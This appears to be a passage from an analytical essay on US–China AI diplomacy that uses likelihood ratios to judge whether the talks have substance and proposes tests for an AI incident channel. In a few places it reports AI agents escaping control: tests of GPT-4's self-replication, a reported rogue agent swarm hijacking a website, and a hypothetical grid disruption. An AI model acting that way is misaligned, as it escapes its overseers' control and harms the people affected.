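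One member of a group of Syrian experts said the group met twice and sent anonymous recommendations, through the UN envoy, to the Syrian government and the opposition. The expert guessed that the government had "binned" them but never found out. From outside, such a group would look successful up to the point where its recommendations reached both delegations.

Paffenholz and Hashem credit Syrian women activists and a women's advisory board with helping to secure nearly 30 per cent of the seats on Syria's Constitutional Committee for women in 2019. UN Women commissioned the study and had helped to launch the board, so the assessment is not neutral. But anyone can count the seats, which makes this better evidence than most of the interviewees' other examples of results. Those were often vague, partly because the work was confidential.

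All this research probably overstates how often transfer happens. Fisher and colleagues note that most of it consists of single case studies, and scholars are more likely to write about a well-known dialogue than about one that quietly ended. The researchers also relied heavily on organisers and participants for information. But wars like those in Yemen and Syria are an unusually hard setting, and governments may be readier to accept advice about a technology they are still learning to regulate. The political scientist David Capie found that transfer in Southeast Asia is most likely in times of change, when decision makers are looking for new ideas.

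### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and declared that humans must stay in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and China's official summary both include this statement. China had not said this before, according to *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (The Public's Radio, 2024).

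Unofficial talks may have contributed to the statement. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had discussed AI and national security since 2019, including AI's connection with nuclear weapons. Two of the Chinese participants have written that both think tanks sent summary reports to their governments. Those reports could have carried ideas from the talks to officials, but to judge whether they influenced the statement, we need to know what the governments were already doing.

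In 2022 the United States joined Britain and France in publicly committing to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so it did not need experts to suggest the idea. From then on, an American expert who proposed this to Chinese colleagues was repeating the US government's position, whether or not the expert had thought of it independently.

The United States then spent at least a year trying to get China to agree. In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said, before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI's role in nuclear command. An expert at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, considered the topic ideal because "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". The press expected a joint declaration,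 but none came, according to the Arms Control Association's *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China*. Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms* reports that the United States publicly asked China for such a declaration in May 2024.

If unofficial talks made a difference, it was probably on the Chinese side, perhaps by helping Beijing understand what Washington meant by human control or by reassuring it that the sentence was not a trap. Evidence for this would be a Chinese participant's briefing note from before the Lima summit, or an official's account of having read one. In its own article from between the two summits, the Brookings Institution says only that the two teams "will support both governments", which is much weaker evidence.

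A simpler explanation is that both governments already wanted humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that neither side's policy depended on the other's, and that they negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. This is plausible because leaders who control nuclear weapons have an obvious interest in not giving that control to a machine. It also fits the year's delay, since China could have held the policy all along and saved the announcement for a summit where it was useful.

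The Biden administration took the credit for the agreement, which Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, called an important first step. According to the readout, the leaders were building on the official AI dialogue and on the two countries' support for each other's AI resolutions at the UN. The readout probably would not have mentioned an unofficial group even if one had helped, because naming it could embarrass the Chinese participants.

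The statement is therefore good evidence of official diplomacy but weak evidence of transfer. It also changed China's stated position more clearly than it changed either government's actions. It does not mention AI in early-warning systems, which could mislead the people making the decision.

### Red lines for AI

Searching official documents for the phrase "red lines" is a poor way to trace influence, because people have long used it for all kinds of limits. At the Lima summit, Xi named four red lines for relations with the United States, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Taiwan was one of them. The phrase was also used in AI policy before the IDAIS scientists published their five red lines for AI in March 2024. In 2019, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger complained that an expert group advising the European Commission had removed it from its ethics guidelines.

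A more useful approach is to trace a particular limit, such as the IDAIS rule that AI systems must not copy themselves without human approval. Developers had worked on this danger before the scientists met. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. That September, a month before the first IDAIS meeting, Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to dangerous capabilities, including autonomous replication. The scientists probably got the idea from the laboratories, although many of the same people had discussed it for years.

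The same problem arises with the risk thresholds that companies promised in Seoul. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published policies based on capability thresholds in 2023, and these are a more likely model for the promise than the IDAIS red lines. The evidence for the red lines' influence is that they came two months before the promise and that Zhipu AI's chief executive had signed them before his company joined the Seoul pledge.

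Two later documents are better candidates. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" that give early warning. IDAIS had already proposed red lines in Beijing and early-warning thresholds in Venice, so the timing and structure are consistent with IDAIS having influenced the framework. But Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 also included early-warning tests. The drafters could have learned from both, and the resemblance is too general to show which mattered more.

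In the same month, the European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must assess their models for several severe risks, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. Yoshua Bengio, one of the conveners of IDAIS, chaired one of the groups that drafted the code. This is evidence for the second step, which is usually missing, because a leading participant in the unofficial talks had a formal role in writing an official document. However, the code also had to implement the EU's AI Act, and hundreds of companies, researchers and campaigners commented on the drafts. Bengio had also published on these risks outside IDAIS, and might have argued for the same rules without it.

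Washington and Beijing are further behind. In July 2026 the analyst Paul Triolo suggested that the two governments define red lines for AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, theft of models and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander, who report the suggestion, think it is too ambitious for the next talks and would postpone red lines until the two sides trust each other more. Triolo's list overlaps with the IDAIS lines on weapons and cyberattacks but leaves out self-copying, the pursuit of power and the deception of regulators. If the governments adopted such a list, scientists could say that official policy now included red lines, but three of the five IDAIS lines would be missing.

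### Former officials and track II participants disagree

People who take part in unofficial (track II) talks may expect more from governments than former officials do. In Kimmel's 2026 poll, seven former US officials gave only two of twelve topics a better than even chance of productive official dialogue, while six track II participants were more hopeful about nearly all twelve.

The track II group also considered the topics more urgent. Everyone rated each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for importance in reducing serious risks. When Kimmel combined the two ratings, the topics that scored highest were chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI models, biosecurity controls, risks from non-state actors, and renewed talks on nuclear risk.

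The poll is too small to measure the gap. If one of the seven former officials changed a rating from 1 to 5, the group's average for that topic would rise by almost 0.6 points. The results for the twelve topics are also not independent, because one optimistic participant can raise the average on all of them. Diplomats outside Kimmel's circle of contacts might have been more hopeful, particularly those whose negotiations had gone better. Chinese officials might also have answered quite differently from these American ones.

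It is also unclear which group is right. The former officials have seen governments reject sensible proposals, but they may be too ready to assume that AI talks will fail as earlier talks did. One of the two topics they considered feasible was nuclear risk, on which the governments had already agreed on a sentence. The track II participants may understand the technical problems better, but they may also be too optimistic, since people who doubt that unofficial talks work seldom spend years attending them.

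Even so, the gap is a good reason not to rely on participants' reports of their influence. When a participant says that officials welcomed a proposal, an outsider should ask which officials and what they did next, since the welcome may only have been polite. Confirmation from the official who received the proposal would be stronger evidence, particularly if that official had no part in organising the talks. A former official's memory of rejecting a proposal would also be useful, since it would at least show that the proposal reached the government.

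### When influence is slow or hidden

Defenders of unofficial talks can object that this standard is unfair. Kaye expects any notable influence on policy to take a long time, and governments value these talks partly because they can deny involvement. A US official who adopts a Chinese colleague's idea may have good reasons to present it as American. The talks could therefore influence policy without leaving any public evidence.

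A lack of visible policy influence is only weak evidence that a young dialogue is performative. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent of substantive dialogues visibly influence policy within five years, and that 2 per cent of performative ones appear to. An observer who starts with a 25 per cent probability that a dialogue is substantive, and sees no influence after five years, should lower it only to 21 per cent. If half of substantive dialogues show some influence within twenty years, and the figure for performative ones is still 2 per cent, seeing none after twenty years would lower the probability from 25 to about 15 per cent, which still does not rule out a substantive dialogue.

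On the five-year figures, a visible match between a proposal and a policy would raise the probability that a dialogue is substantive from 25 to 77 per cent, but only if coincidental matches are rare, and for popular ideas they are common. Nearly everyone wants humans to control nuclear weapons, so even a performative dialogue is likely to have endorsed the idea before governments did. If 15 per cent of performative dialogues could point to such a match, finding one would raise the probability only to 31 per cent. A match on an unusual proposal is much better evidence, for example when a particular testing threshold appears in a regulation soon after a participant briefed the regulator.

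Secrecy also doesn't justify assuming that a dialogue had influence. Influence is sometimes quick and visible. The Soviet government, for example, approved the American seismometers in Kazakhstan within a week of the Moscow workshop. Even when the final decision takes years, there can be earlier signs of influence, such as an official observer at a meeting or a participant's move into a ministry.

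Organisers who expect their influence to be slow and deniable could make it easier to check later. After each meeting, they could deposit a dated copy of their proposals and a list of the officials they briefed with a library or university in a third country, to stay sealed for twenty years. Historians could then compare the proposals with government files from the time. The record would include proposals that had no effect, which participants are less likely to mention in their memoirs.

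## Combining the indicators in one judgement, worked on the official US–China AI talks

The official US–China AI talks are a good case for using all five indicators together because both governments announce results, journalists follow every round, and the talks have already stopped once and restarted.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. The foreign ministry led the Chinese side, but according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China's science and industry ministries, its planning commission and its internet regulator also took part. MacCarthy and Schonander's view that American technical experts were mismatched with Chinese diplomats may therefore be too simple. Sandia National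 Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the official talks modest.

The talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a former official who had urged the incoming team to continue them but found little interest. The Asia Society reports that the State Department position behind the talks also disappeared. Attitudes changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's powerful new model Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that May to hold government talks on AI.

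The new series of talks began in New York on 20 September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer said the talks had left out chip export controls, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen.

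Four days later Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China wanted the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Even so, at the end of the Washington summit both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

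In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions" about the countries' differences in the speech, which was reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

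Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after that. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how this would work. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

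### What each side reported

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts, 20 September | Bessent proposed them | Xinhua mentioned only "AI-related issues" |
| Incident channel, 26 September | Agreed | Agreed |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | The foreign ministry "respects" Trump's term, but official texts still say AI |
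| Guardrails, 19 November | "Minimum guardrails", undefined | Not mentioned |
| Humans and military AI, 19 November | Humans must take part in major military actions | Xi wants AI always "under human control", with no mention of the military |

The channel is the strongest item in the table because Beijing publicly ignored the proposal, then endorsed it in writing six days later. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a very short announcement, gave the channel its own sentence.

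The evidence for the military agreement is weaker. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi speaks about human control in general. The report leaves out the military agreement, the guardrails and the incident channel. Bessent may have overstated a general remark by Xi, or Beijing may not want to discuss its armed forces in public. But Beijing included the sentence on nuclear weapons in its own summary of the 2024 Lima summit, so it is sometimes willing to publish such agreements.

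Bessent's own wording is also unclear. In the CNBC interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first would cover even software that decides which spare parts to order, while the second lets each government decide what is major.

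The disagreement over terminology is harmless, but it is a reason to read the American accounts carefully. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the term and attached importance to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The White House seems to have reported a polite response as an agreement, and it could have done the same in Shenzhen.

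### Grading the talks

| Indicator | Evidence for substance | Evidence against | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Almost none in public | Almost none in public | No information |
| Joint statements | A dated exchange and a channel, in both texts | Nobody defined an incident or a guardrail | Weakly for |
| Technical follow-up | Bessent expected an exchange on testing | No published result | Weakly against |
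| Continuation in bad times | Shenzhen went ahead despite the chip restrictions | The Geneva talks lapsed for two years | Mixed, weak |
| Action by governments | Beijing accepted an American proposal | No named staff or procedure | Weakly for |

Candour gets no grade because no participant has published an account of the discussions. Li Chenggang called the New York talks "not bad", which is too vague to show how candid they were. Bessent's warning about illusions was franker, but he was addressing an American audience and the message was popular in Washington.

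The promises score only moderately on the ten-point scale for specific clauses. The promise of another exchange scores 6 because it names two governments and a month, but not who would meet or at what level. The channel scores 4 because it has no starting date and nobody to check it. "Minimum guardrails" scores 1 at most.

It is unclear whether the governments kept the November promise. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of experts. Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. If a conversation over one agenda item is enough, the promise required very little.

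Paul Triolo had modest expectations for technical work before the New York talks. In the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, he expected the governments to try to agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model. They have not published a definition, but only ten weeks passed between the Washington summit and early December, and even a serious group might need longer. The known leaders of the talks are trade and finance officials, and neither side has named the specialists who work under them.

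The two-year pause counts mainly against the Geneva talks. They ended because a new administration had other interests, not because of a crisis, which suggests that few American agencies had come to depend on them. The current administration started its own series of talks, so the earlier failure is only a mild reason to expect this one to fail too.

Shenzhen was an easy test of the new series. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the chip restrictions among the things that could strain relations, but Beijing did not cancel the meeting. The presidents were also discussing a trade truce and tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and Xi was hosting leaders from across the Asia-Pacific that week, so Beijing would almost certainly have held the summit even without AI on the agenda.

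Beijing's acceptance of the channel is the best evidence of substance, because the definition requires a government to change its plans after talks. Two facts weaken this evidence. The White House already wanted a channel in May, so officials may have settled the matter before New York. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), nobody had said publicly by 17 November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

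### Why the grades cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying together a likelihood ratio for each grade would be correct only if the observations were independent of one another among substantive dialogues and also among performative ones. Here they clearly are not. One sentence, the promise of a channel, even appears twice in the table of grades, as a clause in a joint statement and as an action by Beijing.

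A shared cause creates the same error in a less obvious way. Trump and Xi both wanted good summits in 2026. That alone could explain why their officials agreed on a text and added a channel to it, and why neither side let the chip restrictions spoil Shenzhen. Geopolitechs argues that Beijing saw the Geneva talks largely as a "cooperation pillar" of the whole relationship, somewhat like earlier talks on climate. Washington at that time treated AI talks as a specialised national security matter, but in 2026 it put them under the cabinet member who also negotiates tariffs. Both governments therefore now have reasons unrelated to AI to be agreeable in these talks.

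An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the leaders want a good summit in 80 per cent of substantive dialogues and 50 per cent of performative ones. If they want one, each of three friendly results (a joint text, a new channel, a meeting that survives a quarrel) has a 90 per cent chance of occurring. If they don't, each has a 20 per cent chance. Whether the dialogue is substantive does not otherwise affect these chances.

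Any one result then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 in a substantive dialogue, and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 in a performative one. The ratio is 1.38. Multiplying three such ratios gives 2.64, which would raise the probability that the dialogue is substantive from 25 to 47 per cent.

The correct calculation asks how often all three results occur together:

- substantive: 0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.2³ = 0.585
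- performative: 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.369

The true ratio is 1.59, which raises the probability only to 35 per cent. More friendly results of this kind would hardly raise it further. With five of them, the correct figure would still be 35 per cent, because they can be evidence only that the leaders want a good summit, and that fact has a ratio of only 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Multiplying the five results' separate ratios would wrongly give 63 per cent.

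An observer can ask whether each piece of evidence would probably have appeared if no summit had been planned. A paragraph in a communiqué would not have, but a duty officer's reply to a test message on an ordinary night probably would. Evidence that probably depended on the summit belongs in one group with a single likelihood ratio, and only the ratios of different groups can be multiplied.

### A range for the official talks

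The public record falls into three groups. The ranges below are judgements, since nobody has data on past AI dialogues to calculate them from.

| Group of evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Products of the summits: both texts, the channel, Shenzhen going ahead | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Work between summits: no published contacts, thresholds or technical exchange | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| The lapse of the Geneva talks | 0.7 to 1 |

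Candour has a ratio of 1, so it does not affect the result. Reasonable people might start with a probability of 20 to 40 per cent that talks of this kind are substantive. The final probability is 11 per cent with the lowest value for every input, 60 per cent with the highest, and about 32 per cent with values near the middle.

The range is wide, but it rules out some confident opinions. Anyone who dismisses the talks as purely performative has to explain why Beijing agreed to the channel in writing, and anyone who calls them a breakthrough has to point to work that officials did between summits. The middle values multiply to about 1.08, so the evidence for and against nearly cancels out for a typical observer, whose current view of the talks is mostly the one they held before seeing it.

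### Checks for 2027

Future evidence could narrow the range quickly. The next table lists five checks on the incident channel, each with a deadline and two invented probabilities of passing, one for a substantive dialogue and one for a performative dialogue. The last two columns show how the result of each check, taken alone, would change an estimate of 30 per cent.

| Check | Deadline | Passes if substantive | Passes if performative | 30% becomes, if passed | 30% becomes, if failed |
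|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides name the agencies that will answer | End of January 2027 | 80% | 50% | 41% | 15% |
| Both sides agree what triggers an alert | End of May 2027 | 50% | 15% | 59% | 20% |
| They exchange a test message | End of May 2027 | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |
| One side sends a first real warning | End of September 2027 | 20% | 2% | 81% | 26% |
| Someone answers during a serious quarrel | The next quarrel | 50% | 10% | 68% | 19% |

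Naming contacts is easy, so a failure to name them would be more informative than success. A real warning would be more informative than the lack of one, because there may be no suitable incident before September. If there isn't, the lack of a warning should not count at all.

The two governments have the most to work out on the alert threshold. Reuters reported, in a story carried by ThePrint, that a swarm of rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents. A threshold of "serious enough to count as a national security event" does not settle whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing if the website had been Chinese. A usable threshold might require an alert whenever an AI agent has operated without permission on computers in the other country for more than 24 hours. To agree on that wording, officials would have to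 discuss what their own companies' systems were doing.

A dispute between the two countries is a demanding test of whether their dialogue is substantive, as the unanswered call of February 2023 showed. The trade truce expires in January 2027, so another test may come soon.

Observers shouldn't multiply these ratios either, since the same few officials would name the contacts, draft the threshold and send the test. Secrecy is a smaller problem than it seems, because the governments could announce that a test had taken place without revealing its content.

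### Unofficial talks and confidential interviews

Unofficial dialogues should be judged differently because they publish less and their influence takes longer to appear. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 per cent of substantive official dialogues have published no concrete result after two years, compared with 60 per cent of performative ones. For unofficial dialogues, where many participants want privacy, the figures might be 60 and 75 per cent. Two years without a concrete published result would then lower a 30 per cent estimate that a dialogue is substantive to about 13 per cent for official talks, but only to about 26 per cent for unofficial ones.

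An observer of unofficial talks therefore has to rely more on who keeps attending, what participants write for readers at home and which of them later join a government. The indicators also have to be grouped differently. The political relationship is still a common cause, though a good summit matters less. But one foundation may pay for the meetings, the glossary and the website that reports on both, so all three may be evidence only of the foundation's willingness to fund them.

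Confidential interviews could supply much of the missing evidence. A trusted third party, such as a university in a country outside the rivalry, would interview every participant separately and publish only totals. The questions should be about events that either happened or didn't:

- Did you learn a fact that changed your advice or your research?
- Which officials or managers did you brief afterwards, and did any of them ask for more?
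- Can you show the interviewer a dated document that changed as a result?

The published result might be that 17 of 24 participants briefed an official, 6 got a follow-up question, and 2 could show a changed document. This would be far more useful than calling the talks constructive. The evaluator should also interview some of the officials who were briefed, as well as people who stopped attending, who probably have the strongest criticisms.

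Totals can still expose people in a small group. If the evaluator reports that all nine Chinese participants criticised their government's policy, readers know that each of them did. Publishing one figure for the whole group and another for the Americans lets readers work out the Chinese figure by subtraction. The evaluator should combine the two sides for sensitive questions and withhold any total that is unanimous or nearly so.

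For the most sensitive questions, survey researchers can use randomised response, which protects participants even from the interviewer. Each participant secretly rolls a die, answers "yes" on a one and "no" on a six, and otherwise tells the truth. Nobody can know whether a particular "yes" was honest, but the evaluator can estimate how many participants would honestly say yes. If 15 of 30 say yes, the estimate is half the group. With 30 participants, however, the standard error is up to about 14 percentage points, so the technique can distinguish "hardly anyone" from "most people" but not much else.

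The evaluator also has to be independent. Organisers who choose the evaluator, pay the fee and can veto publication will tend to publish only good results. Before the first interview, they should commit to publishing the results. Some Chinese participants may still need permission to talk to a foreign evaluator, and those who get it could be the most cautious. Two evaluators, one from each country, might get more honest answers if they agree on the questions and exchange only totals.

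### When organisers know the indicators

Once observers reward certain signs, organisers have a reason to produce them. For example, this clause would score 10 on the ten-point scale: "Each government shall send the other a list of three contacts by 1 March, at its own expense, and the secretariat shall confirm receipt." It specifies everything the scale covers, but both governments could comply by sending their foreign ministries' switchboard numbers.

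Glossaries have become especially easy to fake. American and Chinese scientists once needed years of discussion to agree on nuclear terms, but a language model can now draft 1,000 bilingual entries in minutes. If 30 per cent of substantive dialogues and 10 per cent of performative ones used to publish a glossary, then seeing one raised the estimated probability that a dialogue was substantive from 30 to 56 per cent. If organisers learn that glossaries impress people and those shares rise to 50 and 40 per cent, a glossary raises the same estimate only to 35 per cent. Observers would then have to read the entries for signs that the two sides debated the terms, such as two definitions of a disputed term and an explanation of the difference.

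Evidence is much harder to fake when the organisers don't control its timing. Suppose, for example, that a neutral party sends three test messages a year through the incident channel at random times. A government that staffs its desk for only 40 of the 168 hours in a week would have a 24 per cent chance of answering any one message promptly, and about a 1 per cent chance of answering all three promptly. Washington and Beijing are 12 or 13 hours apart, so a desk that keeps office hours in one capital would be empty for most of the working day in the other.

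Warnings given before an incident reaches the news are also hard to fake, because the government needs a real incident and has to admit to it. A participant's criticism of official policy in an article for domestic readers is hard to fake too, as is spending that continues for years after the publicity ends. Ordinary statements, numbered lists and attendance by famous people are easy to game.

Some gaming of the indicators is useful, though. If the US and China name contacts only to impress journalists, an official can still call those contacts in an emergency.

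### Whether the channel would lower risk

Serious talks don't necessarily make anyone safer, and a channel that two presidents announced for publicity might still prevent a disaster ten years later. To judge the effect on risk, we have to ask which hazard the talks make less likely or less harmful than it would have been without them, and through what steps.

The most plausible hazard for the incident channel is that one government mistakes an accident for an attack, which a text from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy considers especially likely with AI-enabled cyber incidents. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape its control and disrupt a Chinese power grid. Beijing suspects an attack and prepares to retaliate. The channel prevents this only if four things happen in time:

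| Step | What could go wrong | Invented probability, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Washington learns that American agents caused the disruption | The company has not noticed or has not reported it | 60% |
| Washington decides to tell Beijing | Officials fear embarrassment, lawsuits or revealing a weakness | 40% |
| The message reaches someone who can act | Nobody answers, or the message waits for approval | 80% |
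| Beijing believes it and holds back | Leaders think the warning is a cover story | 50% |

Each figure is the probability of a step once the earlier ones have succeeded, so they can be multiplied, which gives just under 10 per cent. In this example, the channel would stop about one in ten of the retaliations that would otherwise follow such an accident.

That still overstates the new channel's effect, because the two governments can already reach each other through embassies and by telephone, and their armed forces are due to get a crisis memorandum. If those would have stopped 4 per cent of the retaliations anyway, the new channel adds about 6 percentage points. If officials were only half as willing to admit an accident, the channel would stop about 5 per cent of retaliations, barely more than the 4 per cent stopped without it.

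The last step, Beijing believing the message, depends on what the message contains. A government that had attacked on purpose would also call the attack an accident, so a bare denial proves little. Beijing would have more reason to believe a message with details it could check, such as the addresses the agents operated from or a command that shut them down. The exchange on testing methods that Bessent described could help, because experts who know how the other side evaluates its models can judge whether a reported failure is plausible. If such details raised the chance of belief from 50 to 80 per cent, the channel would work in about 15 per cent of cases instead of 10.

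Alerts help much less with other hazards. They might help one country block a biological threat that the other had spotted, but they would not make a model safer before release or slow a company that skips its tests. An exchange on testing might do either if laboratories changed their procedures because of it. Countries also cannot use any channel to warn each other about agents that nobody has detected.

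The channel could also do harm. An attacker could falsely report an accident to delay the other country's response, and one discovered lie would make later warnings useless. Politicians who oppose rules for AI companies might cite the channel as proof that governments have the danger under control. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said he would not allow "strong regulations" that tried to control the technology, according to BigGo Finance. If the channel made it easier to reject a rule that would have prevented accidents, it could lead to more accidents in both countries.
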